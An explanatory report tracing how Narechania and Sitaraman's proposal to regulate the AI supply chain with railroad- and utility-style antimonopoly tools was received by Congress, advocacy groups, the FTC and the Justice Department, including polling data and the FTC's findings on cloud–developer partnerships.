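# How policymakers, advocates and critics received Narechania and Sitaraman's antimonopoly proposal for AI

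## What did Narechania and Sitaraman propose?

In October 2023 the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in a white paper, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, that the companies supplying AI should be subject to the kind of rules written for railroads and telephone companies. For more than a century governments have written such rules for industries that other businesses depend on and that few firms can afford to enter. American railroads had to publish their rates and charge them to every shipper, and telephone companies had to connect their customers to rival networks. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA), a policy research centre at Vanderbilt University, published the white paper, and a revised version appeared in volume 43 of the *Yale Law & Policy Review* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024).

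Narechania teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and had already argued in a 2022 *Iowa Law Review* article that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. Sitaraman teaches at Vanderbilt, directs the VPA, and co-wrote a 2022 textbook on the law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law), which governs sectors such as railroads, telecommunications and energy.

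A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would add a lot of cost without reaching any new houses. In machine learning, a developer pays a large sum to train a model and comparatively little each time someone uses it. Data also creates a feedback loop. The first application in a market collects its users' queries, the developer trains on them, and the improved application attracts more queries. Narechania and Sitaraman limit this claim to some models, mainly those that keep learning from use. Most of their remedies require only that a handful of firms control something everyone else needs, even if the market is not strictly a natural monopoly.

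### The AI technology stack

Narechania and Sitaraman begin their proposal by dividing the AI supply chain, which investors and engineers call a technology stack, into four layers.

The bottom layer is hardware, especially the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which developers train models. Nvidia designs most of them, and estimates of its share of the GPU market for AI ranged from 80 to 95 percent. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (TSMC) makes Nvidia's chips, and Samsung was the only other company that could make chips as small and powerful. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the photolithography machines needed to make the smallest chips, and each machine costs up to $200 million.

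The next market is cloud computing, in which companies rent out processing power and storage in large data centres. Amazon Web Services had between 30 and 40 percent of this market, Microsoft Azure had close to 20 percent, and Google Cloud had less. Entry is expensive, and customers seldom leave, because their engineers know one system and because some providers charge "egress fees" to anyone who takes data out. Some businesses have said that a 20 percent discount would not make them switch.

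The third layer consists of models, the data that go into them, and the channels through which outsiders reach them. One such channel is the application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that its developer keeps private. Narechania and Sitaraman give no market shares for this layer. They predict that many fields will end up with one or a few large models, based on barriers to entry such as the cost of good data and computing power.

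Applications are the top layer, where new companies appear all the time. An application depends on every layer beneath it. At the time, ChatGPT ran on the model GPT-4, which ran on Azure, which ran on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

The Nvidia range comes from press reports from February to July 2023, and the cloud shares come mostly from analysts' counts for 2021. The 2024 article repeats both. Economists and industry groups also dispute how concentrated the sector is. Narechania and Sitaraman expect the broad picture to last, and their argument depends on this, because they answer the complaint that AI moves too fast for regulators by saying that its industrial organization is fairly stable. Their own account fits a little awkwardly with that claim. They describe Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft designing chips to avoid relying on Nvidia, and Nvidia moving into cloud services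 in response. On a charitable reading, the barriers that protect leading firms (capital, data and switching costs) seem stable even if the position of any one firm is not.

### A cloud provider with a stake in a model developer

Narechania and Sitaraman worry about high prices within a layer, but they focus more on what a firm with power in one layer can do in the next. In an October 2023 policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they give the example of Microsoft, which sells cloud computing through Azure and has a financial stake in OpenAI.

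Suppose a start-up trains its own language model on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and sells it in competition with OpenAI. Microsoft earns money from the start-up's use of Azure and from its stake in OpenAI. It could charge the start-up more than it charges OpenAI, serve it last when chips are scarce, or even refuse to serve it at all. Sitaraman and Narechania present such favouritism as something Azure could do and cite no instance of it. Their examples of preferential treatment come from hardware, where press reports described Nvidia and TSMC serving some customers ahead of others.

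Structural separation, a rule that bars a firm in one line of business from operating in another, would remove the motive. The model is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from carrying the goods of companies in which they held a stake. A similar rule for the cloud would make Microsoft choose between Azure and its stake in OpenAI, if legislators wrote it to cover investments as well as outright ownership. Neither version of the paper includes a draft of the rule. Regulators could easily enforce it because they would only need to check which businesses a company is in. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the layers above it, but they would let firms combine chips and cloud for now because doing so may bring engineering gains.

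A separated Azure could still overcharge everybody or pick its customers. The nondiscrimination rule addresses this by requiring a company to serve all customers, including rivals, on the same terms as its own business lines. Under this rule alone, Microsoft could keep its stake, but Azure would have to publish uniform prices and offer the start-up what it offers OpenAI. In some industries, regulators go further and set the price. The rule is hard to enforce because someone has to audit how Azure allocates its machines, or wait for complaints from companies that may be afraid to report a supplier they cannot do without. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that nondiscrimination may be second best when used by itself against self-preferencing.

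Interoperability rules would make it easier for the start-up to leave its cloud provider. Telephone companies were once made to let departing customers keep their numbers, which made changing provider much easier. Common technical standards among clouds would let the start-up train its model on Azure and run it elsewhere, or move altogether. Microsoft would still have reasons to favour OpenAI, but it would lose some of its power over the start-up. How much this helps depends on where the start-up can go, and with three large providers, the next one may well have its own models to promote. Narechania and Sitaraman also suggest a more ambitious rule for sharing data, under which competitors would jointly train one model while each kept its data on its own systems, a technique called federated learning.

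A public cloud would let the start-up rent computing power from a provider with no commercial model of its own to favour. It would be a public option, a government service offered alongside private ones, and its prices would put some pressure on private providers. Narechania and Sitaraman warn, however, that the National AI Research Resource, a federal plan to give researchers computing power, might simply buy that power from the big cloud companies. Public money would then strengthen the companies it was meant to provide an alternative to.

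The proposal has four parts: NPU law (which includes separation, nondiscrimination and interoperability), public options, industrial policy and cooperatives. Industrial policy means public investment in domestic production, such as the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to semiconductors in 2022. The authors ask officials to weigh competition when they choose whom to fund, since a subsidy to the leading firm may only extend its lead. A cooperative is a firm that its users own. Universities, nonprofits and government could own a research cloud together, or people might earn shares in a model by contributing data to it. Cooperatives are the most speculative of the four parts, and the authors introduce them with "One might even imagine".

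All of these are antimonopoly tools under Narechania and Sitaraman's definition, which covers antitrust law and other policies against the economic, political and social harms of monopoly and oligopoly. They leave open who should adopt the tools, but suggest that courts could develop some through the common law and that agencies could write others into regulations under existing statutes. Congress could enact any of them. The paper offers legislators options but not draft legislation.

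### Why rules in advance

Antitrust law already forbids a dominant firm to abuse its power, so the start-up might sue. To explain why they don't rely on such suits alone, Narechania and Sitaraman compare ex ante rules, which structure a market before harm occurs, with ex post enforcement, which proceeds case by case afterward.

Part of the answer is that the Supreme Court has narrowed several of the claims that a plaintiff in this industry would bring. Under a 1993 decision, a newcomer that accuses a cloud company of selling below cost to drive it out must show that the company could later recover its losses. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers complained that AT&T charged them high wholesale prices and undercut them at retail. The Court held that because AT&T had no duty to sell to them wholesale, it did not have to set prices that let them compete with its own retail business. A similar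 claim by the start-up on Azure would probably fail for the same reason unless the start-up could first establish that Microsoft had a duty to deal with it. The "essential facility" doctrine, which requires a monopolist to share a facility that competitors cannot reproduce, might supply that duty, but in *Trinko* (2004) the Court declined either to adopt or to reject it.

The other problems are procedural. An antitrust case can take years, and by the time a court rules, customers may have permanently committed to the dominant firm. Each case also binds only its own defendant, so agencies with limited budgets would have to sue one company after another. Private companies could sue instead, but they have reasons not to, because each firm in the stack buys from the next.

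Narechania and Sitaraman want to keep antitrust enforcement, which they credit with deterring bad conduct well beyond the case at hand, but they consider it insufficient. Their comparison of antitrust with regulation is somewhat lopsided. They judge antitrust by its record in the courts, but they judge regulatory agencies largely by their design, as expert, flexible bodies open to public comment. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe how corporate lobbying delays and weakens regulation, but they treat this as a reason to regulate AI quickly, because an industry that regulators leave alone while it is young will have more political power to resist them later, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma.

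They also argue that regulation would not slow innovation. Investors avoid start-ups that a dominant platform is likely to copy or crush, they say, so rules that protect those start-ups should bring investment back. They cite the internet as a precedent, where companies offering online services flourished while regulators kept network owners from favouring their own services.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

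The white paper has a section on entry restrictions and licensing that the 2024 article lacks. It says governments limit who may enter an industry to ensure safety, to prevent wasteful duplication like that of the early railroads, and to sustain service for customers who are expensive to reach. Applied to AI, this could mean government approval for certain models, as for medical devices, and a duty on cloud providers to "know their customers", as banks must. The article mentions only in passing that governments could require licences of people who use cloud services or models. A licensing rule can limit the number of competitors, which is consistent with the idea that some parts of AI are natural monopolies. The NPU tools that remain in the article either open a market or constrain the firms already in it, without keeping newcomers out.

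The article adds a section on open-source models, which their developers release for others to download and adapt. The white paper had doubted in one paragraph that such models would upset the dominant firms, and the article defends that view at length. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that models vary in how open they are, and that Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 forbids its use without permission in applications with more than 700 million users. They argue that a free model does nothing about concentration in chips and cloud computing, and that whoever deploys it at scale must still rent from the big providers. Those providers can then favour their own products or copy a successful one, as Amazon did when it built a database service on the open-source MongoDB. Openness can even help a firm stay dominant, they argue, since Google gives away Android and the mobile market has two viable operating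 systems.

Smaller revisions mostly soften the claims. Ex ante rules, described as "superior" to antitrust suits in 2023, became "important complements" in 2024. The claim that a public cloud "would increase competition" is now qualified with "marginally". A new footnote limits the case for ex ante rules to situations where policymakers judge that the benefits exceed the costs, including the risk that a badly aimed rule creates barriers of its own. The 2024 version also drops a passage on AI and the loss of middle-class jobs, and no longer cites the regulated airlines as an example of successful policy.

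The acknowledgments also grew, and now include Tim Wu, a law professor who is, with Lina Khan, a leading figure of the neo-Brandeisian movement. This school of antitrust thought, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, treats concentrated private power as a harm beyond its effect on prices. That concern appears throughout the proposal, most openly in its discussion of democracy, and the proposal cites Khan's work on Amazon and on separating platforms from commerce. Narechania had also written with Wu on internet regulation in 2014. But Narechania and Sitaraman do not call their work neo-Brandeisian in either version. They instead name law and political economy, a movement in legal scholarship that studies how law distributes power and wealth and objects to judging it by economic efficiency alone. They say that their work contributes to this movement "perhaps indirectly", and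 more directly to the revival of NPU law.

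## Who took up the proposal in Congress and among advocates?

The VPA released the white paper on 10 October 2023 with the policy brief, an opinion poll and a second paper, in which Sitaraman and the VPA analyst Ramsay Eyre proposed a "U.S. AI Service" of government technologists. Natalie Foster, president of the advocacy group Economic Security Project (ESP), called the proposals "a common sense framework for the future" in the launch announcement, which ESP posted as *New Poll* (2023). ESP's support from the first day matters because much of the later uptake came through ESP or the VPA.

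### The poll

The VPA commissioned the poll from the survey firm SSRS, which questioned 1,006 American adults from 8 to 11 September 2023, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Two of the questions covered the white paper's main tools fairly directly. *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) gives the wording. In one question, the pollsters told respondents that Amazon, Microsoft and Google "have captured the market for processing power" and asked whether the government should regulate them as public utilities. They explained that the companies would then have to give small businesses equal access and charge "transparent, uniform prices", which is a nondiscrimination rule. The other question was about breaking up the big AI companies, which is close to structural separation.

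| Percentage in favour | All | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federal agency to regulate the use of AI | 62 | 54 | 59 | 76 |
| Regulating big tech companies as public utilities | 76 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| Breaking up the big AI companies | 68 | 67 | 65 | 71 |
| A team of government AI experts | 77 | 65 | 79 | 86 |
| Government AI experts instead of contractors, after a "big government" objection | 62 | 44 | 62 | 82 |

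The utility rule has the most support of the three regulatory ideas, and its question also has the most favourable wording. Respondents heard what the rule would do for small businesses but no argument against it. The break-up question included the companies' argument that they can provide better services if they have more control, though it gave one side two sentences and the other only one.

The last two rows of the table give some idea of how much an objection matters. Among Republicans, 65 percent supported a team of government experts when they heard only the case for it. After hearing that some people think government is "already too big and bloated", 44 percent preferred government experts to private contractors. Support among Democrats hardly changed. The second question also forces a choice, but the 21-point drop suggests that Republican support for utility regulation, at 73 percent,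 would also shrink in a real political fight.

The launch announcement also went beyond the survey questions in reporting two results. It reported that 73 percent would support a publicly run "cloud computing system" to compete with big tech, and that 81 percent wanted one for researchers. The questions were about a publicly run "technology hub" and never mentioned the cloud. The safest result to cite is probably the 62 percent who wanted a federal agency, because SSRS asked that question without a preamble.

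### Washington, October and November 2023

On 25 October the VPA and ESP hosted a public conversation in Washington between Sitaraman and ESP co-founder Chris Hughes. According to ESP's account, *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (2023), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, attended. The speakers recommended structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and a public option. ESP's account quotes neither politician, so their attendance shows little beyond interest from both parties.

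Sitaraman's team also briefed White House, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and congressional staff that month, according to *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*, an article from his employer, Vanderbilt Law School. In it, the VPA's executive director said that "these ideas are gaining traction". This is the VPA's own description of its reach. It is good evidence that officials heard the proposal in the month it came out, but it doesn't show what they did with it.

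The proposal reached Congress most clearly two weeks later, on 8 November, when Sitaraman took part in the AI Insight Forum, a series of closed-door meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held to prepare senators for AI legislation. The *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (2023) "draws heavily upon" the policy brief, according to a footnote that also refers readers to the white paper for a longer treatment. The link between the proposal and the Senate record is therefore certain, but Sitaraman made it himself, by invitation.

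Sitaraman asked Congress to pass a comprehensive statute for AI, with tools suited to the sector, as it had done for transport, telecommunications, energy and banking. He was most definite about cloud providers, which he wrote "should be required" to serve all customers, treat downstream businesses alike and publish uniform prices. He suggested that Congress could separate the cloud from the layers above it and could extend the nondiscrimination rule to models and their APIs, so that application developers could count on access. He mostly asked lawmakers to "consider" the remaining tools, and he named no bill.

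Parts of Sitaraman's statement to senators go beyond the white paper or are bolder. He told them that machine learning "has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, even under narrow definitions", a claim that he and Narechania had limited to some models. He also suggested that applications could register with the model or cloud they use, so that regulators could trace dangerous applications, and that licensing could keep foreign owners out of parts of the stack. He proposed public data resources in case private owners of data raised prices or refused to supply a competitor. Licensing, which had a full paragraph in the statement, was the only tool on the list that directly addressed safety, and much of Washington was discussing AI in terms of safety in late 2023.

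### Which advocates used the brief?

ESP's use of the work is the best documented. In 2024 it brought about 30 people to Washington to discuss public AI, meaning AI infrastructure that government builds or funds for public purposes. ESP reported in *Designing a Public AI Workshop* (2024) that participants assessed projects and investments with a framework drawn from a Mozilla paper and the VPA's brief on antimonopoly tools. They debated where in the stack public money could change a market that a few firms already dominate, and how to avoid subsidising what private companies would build anyway. Narechania and Sitaraman had raised a similar worry about the National AI Research Resource.

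Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), also appears in ESP's report, where she says that public AI "is so important". Her remarks concern public AI in general and mention neither the brief nor any rule for private companies, so they don't show that she adopted the proposal. ESP was already a partner when it used the brief in its workshop. It had co-hosted the October 2023 event, and Foster wrote an article with Sitaraman for Politico in March 2024 on what states could do about concentration in the AI stack.

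It is less clear whether a letter to the White House drew on the proposal. On 4 December 2023 eleven groups, including ESP, wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president. They thought President Biden's recent executive order on AI did too little about competition, and they urged the administration to explore "tools such as structural separation, non-discrimination, and public options". ESP had listed the same three tools, in the same order, in its account of the October event. But the letter, which the campaign group Tech Oversight (2023) published, does not cite the white paper or the brief. On the threat AI poses to competition, it cites a report by the Open Markets Institute, an article in Politico and an essay by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.

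ESP may well have carried the list from one document to the other. But the tools are much older than the white paper, and any of the eleven groups could have supplied them. The signatories also had some faith that open-source software could act as a counterweight to big tech, an idea that Narechania and Sitaraman had doubted two months earlier.

The Open Markets Institute, a nonprofit in Washington and Brussels that campaigns against monopoly, seems to have reached similar conclusions independently. It published its main report on the subject, *AI in the Public Interest*, on 15 November 2023, five weeks after the white paper. In March 2025, it answered a request from the Trump administration's OSTP for advice on a national AI plan. Its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* says that government should treat cloud computing as a public utility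 with "fair, transparent, and non-discriminatory access and pricing", and build public computing capacity. These passages closely resemble the VPA brief, but none of the submission's 18 footnotes cites Narechania or Sitaraman.

Open Markets also reasons differently, supporting utility regulation partly on free speech grounds and citing Amazon's decisions to stop hosting WikiLeaks in 2010 and the social network Parler in 2021. It wants enforcers to make dominant companies sell their cloud businesses as a remedy for antitrust violations, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman want separation in advance. It also calls open-source AI a potentially "vital check" on big tech. Open Markets repeated the cloud recommendation in a shorter brief, *AI and Market Concentration*, which it said built on its own earlier reports.

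The work of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, resembles the proposal less closely. AI Now and Open Markets hosted an event on 15 November 2023 at which the FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya described big tech companies controlling most of what it takes to dominate AI, from semiconductors and cloud computing to models and the user interface. AI Now's report of the speech, *The AI Supply Chain*, describes roughly the same layers that Sitaraman had described to the Senate a week earlier, though anyone tracing the industry from chips to chatbots would describe them too. In *A Roadmap for Action*, AI Now urges campaigners to connect AI with movements for "economic populism and against tech oligarchy". This is a plan for building political support, which the white paper hardly discusses, and it shares the white paper's diagnosis more than its legal method.

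Other scholars working on the same questions have made arguments that overlap with the proposal, though they were not necessarily influenced by it. Jai Vipra, of the research centre GovAI, and the economist Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, which is close to what Narechania claimed in 2022. Vipra and Korinek would start by having antitrust authorities keep the market open to challengers, while Narechania and Sitaraman rely mainly on regulation.

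Jiawei Zhang, a legal scholar in Munich, accepts the white paper's concern about concentration but rejects licensing, one of its proposed tools. In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024), he argues that competition among chatbots, and between chatbots and other sources of information, can limit harms such as misinformation, so licensing is unnecessary and may damage that competition. He still endorses "market-based and technology-neutral" tools against concentration. The article is about what chatbots say, so it overlaps only slightly with the proposal.

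### The VPA's own sequels

The VPA, which published the white paper, did the most with it. Its publications list, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, shows the proposal growing into a research programme. In February 2024 the VPA proposed ways to stop federal AI contracts from strengthening the dominant firms. In two papers that September, it argued for public AI on national security grounds and for using the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industrial supplies, to obtain hardware for a public cloud. In May 2025 Sitaraman and Karun Parek surveyed government AI programmes in nine countries.

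Asad Ramzanali wrote or co-wrote the two papers that most directly develop the utility rules. He is the VPA's director of AI and technology policy and a former chief of staff at OSTP, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026). His *How to Regulate the Cloud* (September 2025) gives a detailed plan for separation, neutrality and interoperability, and says government should designate the cloud as critical infrastructure. *AI Neutrality*, which he wrote with Akhil Rajan and published in January 2026, applies the nondiscrimination rule one layer up, to the models that start-ups depend on from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It includes a case study of a model company picking winners and losers. The 2023 brief had no such case for the cloud, so this one fills a gap in the argument, though at a different layer.

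In March 2026 the VPA published *After the AI Crash*, a set of reforms for Congress to consider if the investment boom collapses. They include a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking, and a plan to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud. The VPA seems to have concluded that Congress might need a crisis before it would restructure the industry.

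Sitaraman set out the basics again on 26 October 2026 in *AI as a Public Utility*, a primer on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project. By then the phrase had spread well beyond antimonopoly circles. Sitaraman cites commentators in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and at Reuters, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said he saw "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". He presents the idea as a common one and doesn't claim credit for it. Altman's remark is weak evidence of support for the proposal, because a company can hope to sell something as indispensable as water without wanting anyone to regulate its prices.

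Lawmakers never had a checklist for deciding which businesses counted as utilities, Sitaraman writes in the primer. They reasoned by analogy, and at various times they included grain elevators, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. These businesses had three things in common: other people needed them in order to do something else, they usually sold services, and competition worked poorly. Competition can work poorly because of natural monopoly, but also because of network effects, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it, or high switching costs, which can give a company an effective monopoly over its existing customers.

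This is a broader case for regulating AI than the Senate statement made. If economists showed that large models are not natural monopolies, a cloud provider whose customers cannot easily leave would still qualify for regulation. Sitaraman also describes goals beyond curbing monopoly, including reliable service, universal access and faster construction of infrastructure. He says some people call the field "antimonopoly", the word in the white paper's title, because it restrains abuses of power.

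### The bills before Congress

Congress has come closest to the proposal in government purchasing. In December 2024 Warren and the Republican senator Eric Schmitt introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, which aims to keep the Pentagon's contracts for cloud computing and AI open to competition. Warren's attendance at the 2023 event and the VPA's procurement paper make a connection to the proposal plausible but don't establish it. The bill is also much narrower than a utility rule, because it would govern only how the Pentagon buys. A start-up renting machines from Azure would gain no right to equal terms.

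By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Party leaders argued about the danger of AI after industry leaders issued a series of grim warnings. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies should slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would give China the lead. It also reported that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for Congress to act immediately.

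The three major proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, follow from that argument. Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that each would set up evaluations of advanced models, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. A company could meet all these requirements and still charge its partner's competitors more for computing power. The MONITOR Act's approval rule does resemble the white paper's licensing section, but Narechania and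 Sitaraman removed that section.

Concern about danger also conflicts directly with competition policy. Agreements among competitors to slow production normally invite an antitrust case, so AI companies have asked for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute call that request "a ruse" and propose another way to organise safety talks until the federal government takes the lead.

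In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), published on 2 December, Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart criticise the federal approach more broadly. They argue that the government has stretched old laws over new technologies and is now adding quick fixes for frontier AI on top. They compare the result to technical debt, programmers' term for the growing cost of building on hurried code. Companies train models on data from social media and data brokers, run them in the cloud and deliver them through search engines, browsers and app stores, and Congress never dealt with the problems in those markets. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to do so now and to create a new expert agency. Their proposal is more definite than the 2023 white paper, which left open who should apply its tools, though it comes partly from inside the VPA.

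People can support an AI agency without supporting antimonopoly rules. In September 2026, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for an agency in *The AI Regulatory Commission* because of AI's risks and the public's growing concern about them. He would prefer a commission of five members whom the president could not remove at will, but he thinks the Supreme Court's recent decisions make it unlikely that Congress can still create one. That obstacle would also matter for utility regulation, since the Interstate Commerce Commission, which oversaw the railroads, was an independent commission of this kind.

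## Did the proposal influence the FTC and the Justice Department?

The FTC was looking into competition in cloud computing and AI months before the white paper came out, so the proposal cannot have prompted that work, though it may have had some effect later. FTC staff invited Sitaraman to speak and published his recommendations, and the agency's chair praised the VPA's research. But neither the FTC's report on the AI partnerships nor the Justice Department's report on competition in AI cites him or Narechania.

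### The FTC started first

In March 2023 the FTC asked the public for comments on the business practices of cloud providers. In May Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, wrote in the *New York Times* that dominant firms could use their control over computing power and data to "exclude or discriminate against downstream rivals". In June FTC staff published a post called *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*. A 2025 FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, lists all three in its notes.

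Khan's sentence describes the same danger as Narechania and Sitaraman's example of a start-up on Azure, and she wrote it five months before they published. The 2024 article cites the March request and the June post, so the only borrowing documented at this stage is by the professors from the FTC.

On 25 January 2024 the FTC opened a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Fortune (2024) put the investments at more than $19 billion. The agency used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it order companies to supply information without accusing them of a violation. It sent orders to all five companies (for Google, to its parent, Alphabet).

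The white paper was then three and a half months old. Vanderbilt's own article, *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington*, says Sitaraman's team briefed FTC staff in October 2023 but doesn't connect that briefing to the 6(b) study. Press reports in late 2023 had described billions of dollars moving between the cloud companies and the developers, and FTC staff write that gaps in this public information motivated them to ask for more.

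### Sitaraman at the FTC's summit

Khan announced the study in her opening remarks at an FTC summit on AI, and Sitaraman spoke on the first panel a few minutes later. According to the FTC's (2024) transcript, the moderator, deputy chief technologist Alex Gaynor, noted that Sitaraman had previously talked about the layers of AI technology and asked him to explain "that framing". Sitaraman described four layers and said that concentration increases toward the bottom.

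The FTC's chief technologist had already divided the stack into three layers that afternoon, counting chips and cloud computing as one. A year later the staff report used four, much like Sitaraman's, and referred to the summit for the framework. Sitaraman may have had a small influence, but the evidence is weak, because the computer scientist Andrew Ng described the same four layers at the Justice Department's workshop in May 2024, and engineers had talked about technology stacks for years.

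Sitaraman also recommended remedies, calling structural separation "very clean and administrable" and explaining nondiscrimination rules, interoperability and the publication of contract terms. In March 2024 FTC staff published these remarks in *Tech Summit on Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of quotations from the panel. Its chapter of ideas for increasing competition quotes only Sitaraman under the headings for structural separation and nondiscrimination, the white paper's two main tools. The staff added that they were only compiling what participants had said.

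Another panelist went almost as far without citing the proposal. Corey Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their Amazon cloud bills, said of the big providers that "it's time to start treating them like a utility". But he thought the common complaint about the cost of moving data out of a cloud was overstated. Moving data out costs about as much as storing it there for four months, he said, which is high but doesn't by itself stop a customer from leaving.

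FTC staff quoted Sitaraman again in a January 2025 post about their partnerships report, identifying him only as a law professor at Vanderbilt. They quoted his warning that cloud companies can absorb other people's ideas into their own products, leaving "less innovation in the model or application layers". The staff then wrote that concerns about the partnerships led the FTC to open its study. Sitaraman's remark cannot have been one of the causes, because he made it after Khan had announced the study.

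### What Khan credited

The best evidence of influence comes from Khan. In June 2024 she told a conference on networks, platforms and utilities, hosted by the VPA in Nashville, that the VPA's work on AI was "so enormously useful". She said it had taken 15 years for anyone to discuss the NPU toolkit in connection with the internet giants of the 2000s, but with AI "from the very get-go this kind of framework is being applied" in policy discussions, which she considered progress.

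These quotations come from an article by the host, Vanderbilt Law School, titled *FTC Chair Commends Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Initiative for Research on Policies*. The article also reports that Khan noted the VPA's "impact on the agency", but that phrase is Vanderbilt's, and it doesn't quote her saying anything similar. She credited the VPA's AI research as a whole, which by then included papers on government technologists and federal purchasing. She didn't name the white paper or connect it to any FTC decision, and the FTC had issued its 6(b) orders five months earlier.

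Khan's praise was substantive, because she singled out the proposal's central idea, that lawmakers should apply utility law to AI early. But she was also easy to convince, since the proposal cites her scholarship.

### The Justice Department's workshop

The link to the Justice Department is weaker. Its Antitrust Division held a one-day workshop with Stanford University on 30 May 2024, but neither Narechania nor Sitaraman appears on the agenda (Department of Justice, *Workshop on Promoting Competition in Artificial Intelligence*) or in the division's summary of the day (Department of Justice, *Promoting Competition in AI*).

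Some speakers shared the proposal's worries. Jayesh Govindarajan of the software company Salesforce warned that if a model is available on only one cloud, other companies will build on that model and cloud together, and customers will end up choosing between closed stacks. The division listed this among its questions for further study. David George, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, worried instead that cloud companies were trying to make models cheap and interchangeable so that developers would earn little from them. A nondiscrimination rule would not prevent this, because a cloud company could treat all developers equally and still leave them earning little.

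The speakers were less enthusiastic about regulation. George said new agencies and compliance duties favour large companies over start-ups, and another investor, Venky Ganesan, expected large companies' lobbyists to overwhelm any regulator.

Blanche Savary de Beauregard, general counsel of the French model developer Mistral, was uneasy even about the FTC's 6(b) study. She said a start-up that works in only one layer needs partners in the others to get computing power and customers. Mistral had a stake in the issue because it had made a deal with Microsoft, but she raised a real difficulty for structural separation. If lawmakers barred cloud companies from investing in developers, they would remove the motive for favouritism, but also a large source of money for companies that might challenge Google's or Amazon's own models. Narechania and Sitaraman would have to show that other investors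 would replace that money.

### What FTC staff found in the partnerships

The five companies supplied documents to the FTC until September 2024, and the agency published its staff report on 17 January 2025. The report gives the sums below, which come mostly from press reports and company statements.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested in the developer | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
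| Developer's promised spending on the investor's cloud | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

The second row explains much of the first. Amazon initially invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. FTC staff call this "circular spending". It lowers the investor's risk because the money it invests returns as revenue. One cloud company wrote internally that even if its partner failed, it could use the new data centres itself or rent them to others.

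Cloud companies also received equity and a share of revenue, in some cases including revenue from the developer's own API. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits was capped at $92 billion, according to press reports. Narechania and Sitaraman would use structural separation to remove this financial motive, and the figure gives some idea of how strong it could be.

The cloud companies' influence over their partners varied. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person had earlier sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one agreement gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

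At least one developer also had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model itself before offering it there. The cloud company had obtained by contract something like the nondiscrimination protection that a start-up renting its machines would need legislation to get.

The argument about access to computing power had few facts behind it, and the staff report adds some. FTC staff found that some partners received discounts significantly larger than certain advertised ones, and that Microsoft had built a supercomputer only for OpenAI. They also quote a 2023 internal document in which a cloud company wrote that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" needing short bursts of GPU time. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips.

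None of this proves discrimination. The cloud company that turned start-ups away was short of machines, and nothing in the published text shows that it singled out its partner's competitors. The staff could not compare the partners' discounts with those other large customers negotiated privately, because they had not asked for that information. The nondiscrimination rule requires published, uniform prices, which would let anyone make the comparison.

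Both documents raise concerns about switching costs, but the white paper is mostly about ordinary cloud customers, whereas FTC staff worried that OpenAI and Anthropic could not leave their cloud providers. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out their own AI chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips must rewrite software as well as move data in order to leave. Interoperability rules would make switching easier, but they would not release a developer from a promise to spend $4 billion with its cloud provider.

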